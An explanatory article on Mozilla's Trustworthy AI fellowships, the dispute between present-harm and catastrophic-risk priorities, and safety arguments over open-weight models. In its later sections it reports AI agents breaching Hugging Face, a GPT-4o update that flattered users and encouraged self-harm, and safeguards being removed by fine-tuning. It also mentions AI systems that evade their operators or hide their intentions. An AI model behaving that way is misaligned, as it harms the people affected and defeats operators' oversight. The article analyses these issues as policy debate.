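# Mozilla's Trustworthy AI Fellowships and the Dispute over Present Harms and Long-Term AI Risk

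## What did Mozilla's Trustworthy AI fellowships fund?

The Mozilla Foundation, founded in 2003, is an American non-profit that promotes an open internet. It is part of Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. The foundation campaigns, makes grants, and pays researchers, lawyers, engineers and activists to spend a year or two as fellows working on a project in the public interest. From 2020 to 2023, many fellows worked on what Mozilla calls trustworthy AI. The foundation's *Mozilla Welcomes Five New Senior Fellows in Tech Policy* (2022) defines this as AI that is demonstrably worthy of trust, judged by accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being.

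Mozilla took up AI while looking for its next cause. When the project began in 1998, the web was defining computing, so Mozilla worked on web standards and a browser. Mozilla wrote that by 2020, data, algorithms and sensors had taken the web's place. *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles* (Alotta, Byrd and colleagues, 2023) dates the Foundation's change of focus to 2019 and attributes it to the speed at which "extractive AI and unrestrained data collection" were reshaping the internet.

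The choice put Mozilla on one side of a long-running division among people who worry about AI. The AI ethics side gives priority to corporate power and present harms, with present harms meaning the damage AI systems already do through discrimination, privacy loss, misinformation and unsafe products. The AI safety side gives priority to catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Catastrophic risk includes existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People in the dispute usually call all catastrophic risk "long-term risk", even when they expect the harm within a few years. "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are shorthand, and some researchers work on both kinds of problem.

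### The 2020 white paper

Mozilla set out its programme in *Creating Trustworthy AI*, published in December 2020. A public draft had come out that May, after what Mozilla described as 18 months of conversations, research and experimentation. The paper covers consumer technology, such as search engines, social networks, online shops and banking algorithms, so loss of control was less relevant to it than to a paper about AI in general.

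The Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) names the main problems, which the executive summary groups into seven challenges:

- monopoly and centralisation
- data privacy and governance
- bias and discrimination
- accountability and transparency
- industry norms
- exploitation of workers and the environment
- safety and security

Under "safety and security," Mozilla warned that bad actors could exploit AI systems to carry out more sophisticated attacks. Its concerns were disinformation, platform manipulation and cyberattacks, all of which involve people misusing a system. The heading does not cover systems that their own operators can no longer control.

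The Mozilla Foundation's *Cultivating Public Interest Technologists* describes the programme's two principles, agency and accountability. Agency means designing AI with the individual's control in mind, emphasising privacy, transparency and well-being. Accountability means being able to hold companies to account when their systems discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. To achieve both, the foundation wanted new norms among the people who build AI, new products, more consumer demand and effective regulation.

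### The fellows and their projects

Mozilla had begun funding this kind of work before the paper came out. In the 2019–2020 round, it placed ten fellows with civil society groups that shared its AI goal. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, went to European Digital Rights to investigate AI and surveillance in migration control. Anouk Ruhaak worked with AlgorithmWatch to explore a platform for donating data, and Harriet Kingaby studied AI-driven advertising for Consumers International. In 2020, a partnership with the Ford Foundation added ten more fellows in Mexico, Brazil, Kenya, India and the Arab world. Some of their work had little to do with AI. For example, the Mozilla Foundation's *Introducing Our 10 Newest Mozilla Fellows* describes a learning network built around books and films, and digital training for a 1.7-million-member organisation in India.

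In 2021 Mozilla narrowed its priorities to transparency, bias and data governance. Mozilla's *Next steps on trustworthy AI* admits that the organization's work on bias was the least developed of the three. In March 2022 the Mozilla Foundation announced six Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI, for terms of up to two years.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist in Ireland, audited datasets used to train large models. She also examined automatic photo-cropping tools. According to Mozilla, she and her collaborators found that those from Twitter, Apple and Google consistently favoured white people over Black people and tended to frame women's bodies instead of their faces.

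Amber Sinha, who ran the Centre for Internet and Society in India, worked on "post facto adequation". The associated rule, which the Mozilla Foundation traces to administrative law, is that a public body must support its decisions with recorded justifications. Sinha asked how to apply this rule when a machine-learning system makes decisions without human involvement in areas such as health technology, finance and the courts.

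Apryl Williams of the University of Michigan studied racial bias in dating apps and wrote a book on it. She also worked on "algorithmic reparation", a framework for correcting structural inequality in machine learning, if necessary by scrapping a system. Bogdana Rakova, an engineer, challenged terms of service that users cannot negotiate. She set out to build an open-source alternative that would let users raise disputes, and by 2023 this had become "Terms-we-Serve-with", a broader framework for fairer agreements.

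In Brazil, Lori Regattieri studied how social media algorithms spread climate disinformation and corporate greenwashing while playing down Indigenous and Afro-Brazilian communities. Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan civic technology group Pollicy, planned a handbook on responsible data collection for African organisations. Her subject seems to have changed, because the Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* directory lists a project on redress for online violence against women in Africa.

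Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and already a fellow, ran a separate project on tools for auditing AI. Raji defined audits as "evaluations with an expectation for accountability". On this view, measuring how well a system works is not enough; somebody must also face consequences when it fails. Internal auditors see the whole system before release but mainly want to limit the company's liability. External auditors, such as journalists, academics and regulators, want to limit harm to the people they represent but usually see very little of how the system works. Both groups were using scattered and often improvised tools, so the project began in February 2022 by mapping what existed. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), a team that included Raji and Birhane, interviewed 35 audit practitioners and compared their needs with 435 tools. The Mozilla Foundation's *Auditing AI* announced grants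 of up to $50,000 each for eight open-source audit projects in 2023.

A parallel programme paid Senior Fellows in Tech Policy. Brandi Geurkink, who had led Mozilla's investigation of YouTube recommendations, joined in 2022, and five others followed in January 2023. The table groups the twelve senior fellows in Mozilla's directory, and Raji, by the main subject of their projects.

| Subject | Fellows and projects | Number |
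|---|---|---|
| Bias and unequal effects | Birhane (training data), Williams (dating apps), Tarcizio Silva (racism and AI law in Brazil), Jasmine McNealy (rural communities in the US) | 4 |
| Transparency, audits and redress | Sinha (recorded justifications), Rakova (user agreements), Raji (audit tools) | 3 |
| Harms on online platforms | Regattieri (climate disinformation), Iyer (violence against women), Lucy Purdon (targeted advertising) | 3 |
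| Public participation in governance | Geurkink (community-led governance), Kristophina Shilongo (AI policy in African states) | 2 |
| Bodily integrity | Julia Keserű (health, biometric and emotion-recognition technology) | 1 |
| Catastrophic or existential risk | None | 0 |

None of the 33 fellowships, including the twenty from 2019 and 2020, had a project on catastrophic risk. This count uses short project descriptions and leaves out Mozilla's other fellowship tracks, so it can't rule out an occasional essay or talk on the subject, but the pattern in what Mozilla funded is clear. Raji's definition of an audit comes close to the subject because it covers any potential harm, including security and other safety issues. But her examples were false arrests, wrongful fraud accusations and blocked access to healthcare and housing.

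### "AI Myths" on superintelligence

One fellow, the philosopher Daniel Leufer, wrote about superintelligence in order to argue against worrying about it. He spent his 2019–2020 fellowship at the digital rights group Access Now. The idea for his project came up at the 2019 RightsCon conference, where people working on AI policy were complaining about misconceptions in their field. Leufer asked technologists, lawyers and designers which were the most harmful and built a website, AI Myths, around eight of them, including "superintelligence is coming soon", "AI has agency" and "the term AI has a clear meaning". The Mozilla Foundation promoted the site as a guide for policymakers, activists and consumers.

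AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* starts by defining superintelligence. Leufer used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's stricter definition, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains, because a pocket calculator would qualify if the term only meant beating humans at something. He argued that no such intellect existed and that nobody was close to building one. Actual AI systems each did one narrow task, and a small change in the rules could make them useless.

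Leufer then discussed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a "Singularity", a merger of human and machine intelligence, by 2045. Kurzweil considered a machine to have human-level intelligence if it could pass the Turing test by convincing a human tester, over text, that it was human. Leufer replied that such a machine might merely be good at deceiving testers.

He relied on the machine learning researcher François Chollet to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design successively better AIs at increasing speed. Chollet holds that intelligence is always specialised to a body, an environment and a set of problems. Humanity already improves its problem-solving through shared tools, he argues, so a better "brain" would only contribute to that existing process. He also expects constraints outside the machine to make each further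 gain harder.

Leufer conceded that nobody can refute speculation about superintelligent AI, though he discussed it in the same paragraph as a superintelligent alien overlord on its way to destroy us. He didn't mind such speculation as science fiction, but he objected when people dismissed the harms of existing systems as short-term issues compared with existential risk. His objection is close to what critics now call the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms.

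The premise about narrow AI was reasonable in 2020 but is no longer true. A single general-purpose language model can now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. Chollet's point about friction doesn't depend on that premise, and people still disagree about how much the outside world would slow down a self-improving AI.

### Birhane's audit of the LAION datasets

The best documented example of research the fellowships funded is Birhane's work on LAION, a family of open datasets that pair images from the web with their captions. LAION data was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many developers believed that a large enough dataset would dilute bad material. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* by comparing LAION-400M, which has 400 million samples, with LAION-2B-en, which has about 2.3 billion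 English image-text pairs.

They drew 100,000 random rows from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets, which gave 3.2 million captions from the smaller one and 12.8 million from the larger. A language model trained to detect hate speech, Pysentimiento, then gave every caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, targeted or aggressive. The main measure was the Hate Content Rate:

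Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions scoring above a threshold) ÷ (captions sampled)

By default, a caption counted if any of its three scores passed 0.5. The rate of such captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. Size alone cannot explain an increase in the rate, so the added captions must have passed the threshold more often.

The detector is crude. One sample caption in the paper, a plea to tell a man to burn his pants, scored 0.517 for aggression and so fails the default test. Such errors inflate the count in both datasets. They would undermine the comparison only if the larger dataset contained disproportionately many such jokes, which is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

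The team also tested models of the same size and architecture, trained on one dataset or the other, on portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset. The models had to match each face to "human being" or to one of seven offensive labels. Those trained on the larger dataset were half as likely to choose "human being". They were twice as likely to label Black women's faces "criminal" and five times as likely to give Black men's faces that label. These results apply to particular models and a particular list of labels, and most applications never pose such a question, but they contradict the hope that scale removes bias.

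Later that year, Birhane and Prabhu (2023) reported the same increase in *Into the LAION's Den*. They also found that the usual remedy, filters that judge only the image, lets harmful captions through. Outsiders could not have done this research on the private datasets of Google or OpenAI, because they had no access to them. Birhane and colleagues called open access "a crucial prerequisite" for any audit, and praised LAION's openness while criticising its contents.

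### The money, and what "long-term" meant

As of November 2023, Mozilla was investing about $20 million a year in philanthropy and advocacy on trustworthy AI, according to Alotta and colleagues. The fellowships were part of that. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, reports that the Foundation spent about $11 million in 2021 on "leadership development", which covers fellowships, a data governance lab and computer science teaching. The Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offers a stipend of $75,000 to fellows placed with a host organisation and $100,000 to independent fellows, plus a project budget of $25,000 each. Ten independent fellows would therefore cost $1.25 million a year, so a dispute about Mozilla's priorities is mostly about the wider programme.

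Outside donors pay for some of the Mozilla Fellowships program. The Ford Foundation's *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program* records a $3 million grant for August 2025 to July 2028.

In the sixth of its ten 2023 funding principles, Mozilla advises other funders to "invest in the long-term when it comes to AI". It meant education for future developers, new business models for looking after data, and trustworthy technical infrastructure, rather than the catastrophic risk that "long-term" would suggest in most arguments about AI. Its director of fellowships, Hanan Elmasu, spoke of "five or 10 years". The example is the Responsible Computing Challenge, which brings ethics into university courses and had reached more than 15,000 students. Alotta and colleagues present such long-term investment as a cure for news coverage "hyper-focused on the dangers of AI". They published three weeks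 after Mozilla's joint statement on AI safety and openness.

### Later rounds

Mozilla's next round of fellowships kept its focus on social justice. The Mozilla Foundation's *Seeking Bold Public Interest Technologists* (2024) invited up to ten senior fellows for two years, with projects that would involve communities historically excluded from the design of AI. After staff cuts late that year, the fellowship returned with a broader scope, and AI became one concern among several. For 2026, the foundation planned up to ten fellows across six areas: privacy, AI audits, climate justice, creators' rights, community control of data, and open infrastructure. Applicants could also propose work outside these areas.

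The current call, for 2027–2028, offers ten 12-month fellowships starting in June 2027, worth up to $125,000 each, according to Opportunities For Africans' *The Mozilla Foundation's Fellowship 2027/2028 for innovators worldwide ($125,000 in funding)* (2026). The themes have shifted considerably since 2022, towards neurotechnology, energy and quantum computing, "sovereign AI", and security and audit infrastructure for small organisations. Another theme, "Raising p(bloom)", is apparently a play on "p(doom)", the AI safety side's slang for the probability of catastrophe. None of the eight themes explicitly mentions catastrophic risk, though the last, "Wildcards", may leave room for it.

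## Should the fellowships have funded work on catastrophic risk?

No prominent critic on the AI safety side appears to have attacked Mozilla's fellowships by name. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, came closest in a late 2023 post, *Attention on existential risk from AI*. He quoted Deborah Raji, who ran Mozilla's project on audit tools, among several people who had called talk of extinction a distraction, but he did not criticise Mozilla or its grants. Other safety-side writers make general arguments about how to spend money or attention on AI. These arguments are relevant to Mozilla, which filled 33 places without a single project on catastrophic risk, but the writers did not apply them to it.

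### Four arguments and the replies to them

The argument from scale is that more is at stake in a catastrophe than in anything else AI might do. The philosopher Huw Price made it in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price's principle is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who wants to ignore the risk of extinction therefore has to show that extinction is extremely improbable, not just less certain than other harms.

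The answer depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose a foundation can make one of two $100,000 grants. The first pays for an audit of a welfare algorithm and has a 50% chance of preventing 1,000 people from wrongly losing benefits, so it helps 500 people on average. The second pays for research on controlling advanced AI. If it has a probability p of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, it saves 8 billion × p people on average.

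| Assumed p | People saved on average | Grant that helps more people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | Research |
| 1 in 16 million | 500 | Equal |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | Audit |

Nobody can say which row is right. The ranking also depends on how bad each harm is. If a death counts as 100 times worse than losing benefits, the research ranks higher in every row. Expert surveys don't help much. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites one in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction, but that figure doesn't show how far $100,000 would reduce the danger.

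The digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, which worked with one of Mozilla's early fellows, objects to this way of reasoning. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. They point out that a probability of AI catastrophe is an opinion, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin flips. They also deny that benefits elsewhere can simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and they suspect that such calculations favour dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains. In their view, human rights violations could erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats, a route to collapse they consider about as plausible as misaligned AI.

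Loi and colleagues' point about probabilities proves less than they want, because a funder who chooses the audit is also guessing. Their point about causes is more useful to Mozilla because, if it is right, fellowships on discrimination and surveillance also provided some protection against catastrophe. They concede, however, that their claim of bias needs empirical research.

The second argument is that catastrophic risk was neglected, and a grant does more good where few others are paying. Benjamin Hilton estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on the problem. He put spending on it at around $50 million in 2020, while companies spent billions on making AI more capable. A few more fellows would have been noticeable in a field that small. Loi and colleagues reply that longtermist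 causes receive "outsized resources", and cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. Both can be true, since a field can be tiny beside the AI industry and still better funded than the groups that investigate the industry's present harms. Mozilla also knew digital rights groups far better than it knew researchers on AI control, so its money may have done more good in digital rights.

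A third argument concerns lead time. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Loi and colleagues quote, accept that advanced AI might solve many of the problems it creates, but write that some problems will come too early for that and that "some solutions need to be started well in advance." Fellowships suit this preparation because they train people as well as producing papers. Someone who started in 2021 would have had five years' experience by 2026.

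Loi and colleagues answer that planning around superintelligence assumes it will arrive, when policy should help decide whether to build it. An essay in Time suggests instead that some preparation is the same for both kinds of harm. Independent auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they could later catch AI systems that subvert human control or copy themselves. That makes Raji's project look at least partly like early groundwork. A legal right for outsiders to inspect a system would help with either danger, but a test for biased lending would not detect a model that hides its intentions.

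The last argument is that people who called superintelligence a myth misjudged the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, makes it in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The group disputes their view that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The response is not about Mozilla, but Daniel Leufer's Mozilla-funded website AI Myths had taken a position similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's in 2020.

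Some sceptics still doubt that superintelligence is achievable. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build it. Leufer's headline claim, that superintelligence wasn't coming soon, has not yet been refuted. But his premise about narrow AI no longer holds, which weakens the case for treating the subject as science fiction. Leufer was only one of 33 fellows, however, and nothing suggests that Mozilla used his site to choose the others.

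### Mozilla's defence

In a May 2023 interview, *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI* (Matsakis, 2023), the president of the Mozilla Foundation called his fears about AI "kind of boring". Surman expected companies to release AI to billions of people without thinking about side effects, as social media companies had done. The conflict between people's interests and those of platforms worried him "much more than the fear of god-like AI". He objected to a few companies controlling the systems, but didn't deny that the systems would be powerful.

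Mozilla answered more fully in February 2024, in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*. Surman, Bdeir and colleagues complained that most of the debate had swung between "unbridled optimism and existential fear". They placed Mozilla among the "AI realists", who are cautiously optimistic about AI and "dedicated to solving present day harms" such as bias and job loss. They also claimed that addressing today's problems through openness and transparency would mitigate "both everyday and catastrophic risks".

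Mozilla's official position is that its existing work helps with catastrophic risk. Surman and colleagues rely on openness to link the two, which is the weak point in their argument because whether openness makes AI safer is itself disputed. They also oversimplify their opponents as people whose restrictions would limit AI's benefits and could make existing risks worse. The Time essay, which takes loss of control seriously, calls for independent audits, safety standards and human oversight, and Mozilla could support most of that.

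In March 2024 Mozilla signed a letter to Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, about the government's new AI Safety Institute. According to Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024), the signatories wanted the institute to cover the whole range of algorithmic harms. They feared that newer concerns would overshadow well-known harms that "warrant continued focus and investment".

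### Does attention to extinction distract from present harms?

That fear is a mild version of the distraction argument. Raji had stated a stronger one in June 2023, saying that a "sci-fi narrative distracts us from those tractable areas" where work could start at once. She returned to the theme that October in an *Atlantic* article, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*, after attending a Senate forum with the heads of several technology companies. The same month Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A focus on hypothetical harms could affect public concern, law and funding differently, so evidence about one doesn't settle the question for the others.

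Hoes and Gilardi tested public concern in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

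The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. They did not make AI seem less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating also rose, by 0.18 points. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

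In the second experiment, however, existential headlines lowered the perceived seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The effect narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive. On balance, the experiments count against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion, at least in the few minutes after someone reads the news.

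These findings provide very little evidence about grants. A foundation has a fixed budget, and its staff can move $1 million from work on biased algorithms to another cause while staying just as worried about bias. The participants also did not include the officials and donors whose attention critics fear losing.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems raises concern about AI, while campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. If they are right, even campaigners who mainly fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

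*Attention on existential risk from AI* examines law and funding up to the end of 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October followed months of publicity about extinction, yet it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Britain's AI Safety Summit fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the order because the organisers of an international summit have reason to choose global problems.

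Grunewald also modelled Google searches. Interest in existential risk was associated with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and less in copyright, and for most other topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that nothing unmeasured drives both kinds of search, an assumption Grunewald admitted is false.

The grant records are more informative. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the wave of publicity about extinction, which was nearly four times as much per year. The foundation also raised its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also focuses on present harms. These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding. They don't show what the groups would have received without the talk of extinction, and foundations can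 take months or longer to change what they fund.

### Who pays for what

In November 2023, Surman told the US Senate that Mozilla and nine other foundations had joined Vice President Kamala Harris in announcing a $200 million investment in trustworthy AI (*AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Mozilla later became a founding member of Humanity AI, a coalition with $500 million to spend over five years, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. On the safety side, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant.

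| Priority | Source of money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Mozilla's philanthropy and advocacy | About $20 million | Each year, as of 2023 |
| Present harms | Ten-foundation pledge | More than $200 million | Announced in 2023, no timetable |
| Present harms | Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years |
| Catastrophic risk | Whole field, in Hilton's estimate | About $50 million | 2020 |
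| Catastrophic risk | Open Philanthropy's AI safety research grants | $336 million | Total cited in 2025 |
| Catastrophic risk | Grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | One grant |

Adding these figures up would be misleading because they mix pledges, totals and single grants, and the coalitions' sums may include money that Mozilla would have spent anyway. Still, they undermine any confident claim that one side had plenty of money and the other had very little. Grants to individual groups look more uneven. Grunewald lists Ford and MacArthur Foundation grants to three leading AI ethics groups totaling $3.28 million for 2023, and the Redwood grant is about eleven times that.

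The balance of funding may soon shift much further towards AI safety. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, Stan reports. The projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market. Anthropic listed in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Berger's figure covers giving to every cause, but if 1% went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, four times Humanity AI's average. Neglectedness would then be a reason to favour Mozilla's choice, though not evidence that the choice was right in 2020. Stan also sees a problem for the safety side, because independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on those companies' share prices.

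### How far apart are the two sides?

The two sides of the funding dispute are closer than the dispute can make them look. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write that both distrust technology companies to regulate themselves, support many of the same rules, and worry that design flaws will become harder to correct once they are built in. They call the split a false binary. In the stereotype, one camp cares about social harms and thinks AI is overhyped, while the other cares about extinction, believes the hype and looks for technical fixes.

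They do find real differences. The main one is over how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control, which contributes to the disputes about urgency and money. The two sides also differ in values. The safety side tends to count total well-being, including that of future generations, whereas the ethics side gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Grunewald, arguing from the safety side, also concluded that the real disagreement is over the size of the risks, and that the argument about distraction draws attention away from it.

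Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch say they take long-term risks seriously and accept that safety research and accountability work could inform each other. They think this exchange fails when longtermists rank extinction above every present harm, because longtermist priorities then always come first.

Even with this shared ground, a funder has to choose, because each fellowship goes to one person. But it does mean Mozilla could have included loss of control without abandoning its approach. For instance, a fellow could have worked out what access outside auditors would need to test whether an AI system evades its operators. A year of that work would have cost about $125,000 at the rates Mozilla offered for 2026.

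### What happened in 2026

Both kinds of harm became easier to document in 2026. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users, and the courts have not yet ruled. Three years earlier, Surman had asked the Senate who should be liable when a chatbot's advice damages a user's mental health. The lawsuits support Mozilla's view that accountability for products already in use is urgent, although none of the fellows' projects was about chatbots and mental health.

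Meanwhile, AI agents belonging to OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that another company's model had behaved harmfully towards people outside a test. Neither incident came near a catastrophe, but the safety side had long warned about systems that act against their operators' wishes. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, one of them Redwood Research, to investigate the breach. This supports the argument from lead time, because Redwood already had the staff and expertise when OpenAI needed them. The investigation was also an example of the outside scrutiny that Raji's project had called for, and safety-side money had made it possible.

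Some of Mozilla's allies have changed their emphasis. The digital rights group Fight for the Future signed the 2024 letter to Raimondo alongside Mozilla. In a September 2026 statement, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, the group's director, Evan Greer, called for strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done "while also preventing future harm". She described unregulated AI as a threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", but insisted that the rules should not undermine open-source models.

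Surman's main concern had hardly changed. In *meet the open source 'rebel alliance'* (2026), he looked to Canada and the European Union to develop open, accountable AI outside the control of a handful of labs.

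## Does the 2023 joint statement show that openness makes AI safer?

The 2023 joint statement asserts that openness makes AI safer but does not show it. It is an open letter of a few hundred words that contains no data and supports the claim with a general appeal to the history of technology. It makes a better case for the weaker claim that secrecy is not the only way to protect people from dangerous AI.

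Mozilla published the joint statement at the end of October 2023, in the same week as Britain's AI Safety Summit and President Biden's executive order. Its signatories worried that fear of existential risk would lead to rules that shut down open-source AI.

The early signatories of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* included Mark Surman, Mitchell Baker and other Mozilla leaders, along with Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane from the fellowships. Joy Buolamwini, campaigners from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan also signed. Yann LeCun of Meta and three people from the French AI company Mistral signed too, and both companies had business reasons to defend open models. More than 1,500 people had signed within about a week, and the total later reached 1,821.

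### From the argument to the slogan

The argument has four steps:

1. Open models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them.
2. The same is true of proprietary technologies.
3. "Increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous."
4. So the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against society-scale harm is "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

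The second step shows that open and closed systems have the same kinds of risk, but not that they have the same amount. The argument depends mostly on the third step, and the signatories gave no example of it. The conclusion is modest, because one alternative that sometimes works is enough to refute the claim that there is only one path. Someone could accept all four steps and still want to keep a model closed if it could help design a virus.

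The letter ends with a much stronger claim, that "openness is an antidote, not a poison". Supporting it would have required comparing the harm that outside scrutiny prevents with the harm that release makes possible, which the signatories didn't attempt. They also acknowledged that they had different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so they can't all have meant that every model should be open.

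The signatories' practical requests were less controversial. They wanted investment in independent research on AI's capabilities and harms, tools to help regulators monitor large systems, and lower barriers for new companies building responsible AI. Regulators could also monitor closed models if the law gave them access.

A week later, Surman and a co-author described the letter more cautiously. In Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), they wrote that it had acknowledged open source as "neither a silver bullet nor a danger", which is hard to reconcile with calling openness an "antidote". They proposed a combination of regulation, open markets and open source, which was an early version of Mozilla's "AI realist" position. They called longer-term risks "more speculative" and warned against shutting down open-source AI over "speculative fears".

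The post's one piece of evidence was that open source had already caught critical bugs in tools used to develop AI, but those bugs were in ordinary software. Birhane's audit of the LAION datasets would have been a better example of outside scrutiny. That audit depended on open data, however, and many developers release a model without its training data.

### Why releasing a model differs from releasing software

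Most of the dispute is about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whether or not its data and code are public.

That same autumn, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out the safety side's objections in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They agreed that open-source software and most open AI so far had done much more good than harm, but they expected this to change for some highly capable models.

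Their first objection was that an open release can't be undone. A company can restrict or withdraw a closed model when it finds a dangerous ability, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have downloaded.

They also doubted that outside scrutiny would work as well for AI models as it does for software. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send users a fix. Nobody can find a model's flaws by reading its billions of numbers, so researchers have to test it, and they often can't tell what is causing the behaviour they find. Even when a fix exists, users have less reason to install it. A software patch usually protects the user, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability the user may want to keep.

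Finally, users can remove safeguards. Seger and colleagues reported that deleting one line of code disabled Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can undo a model's learned refusals or add dangerous skills, and it costs far less than building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost at least $1.7 million to train, and that anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

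They still thought openness helps, though more with complex safety problems than with simple bugs, and suggested getting many of the same benefits by giving selected auditors and researchers special access. That would meet much of Mozilla's first two requests without releasing any weights. But it would leave companies or governments to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, which is the kind of control Mozilla wanted to avoid.

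The objections have held up. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards on any model, so developers can only make removing them more laborious. Seger is one of the paper's 22 authors, but so is Shayne Longpre, who signed Mozilla's statement. The paper compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model, with more than 3 million downloads a month.

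One newer defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Studies have found that this can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and one method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though another team's attempt failed. Filtering may also be poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

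Casper and colleagues credit open weights with safety benefits. For example, the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier.

### The reply from marginal risk

Defenders of open models answer that critics count dangers that would exist anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes this reply precise by defining marginal risk as the extra danger of misuse that open models create, compared with closed models or with existing technology such as web search. If an open model only repeats information about a virus that is already on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is close to zero. At least nine of the paper's 25 authors had signed Mozilla's statement.

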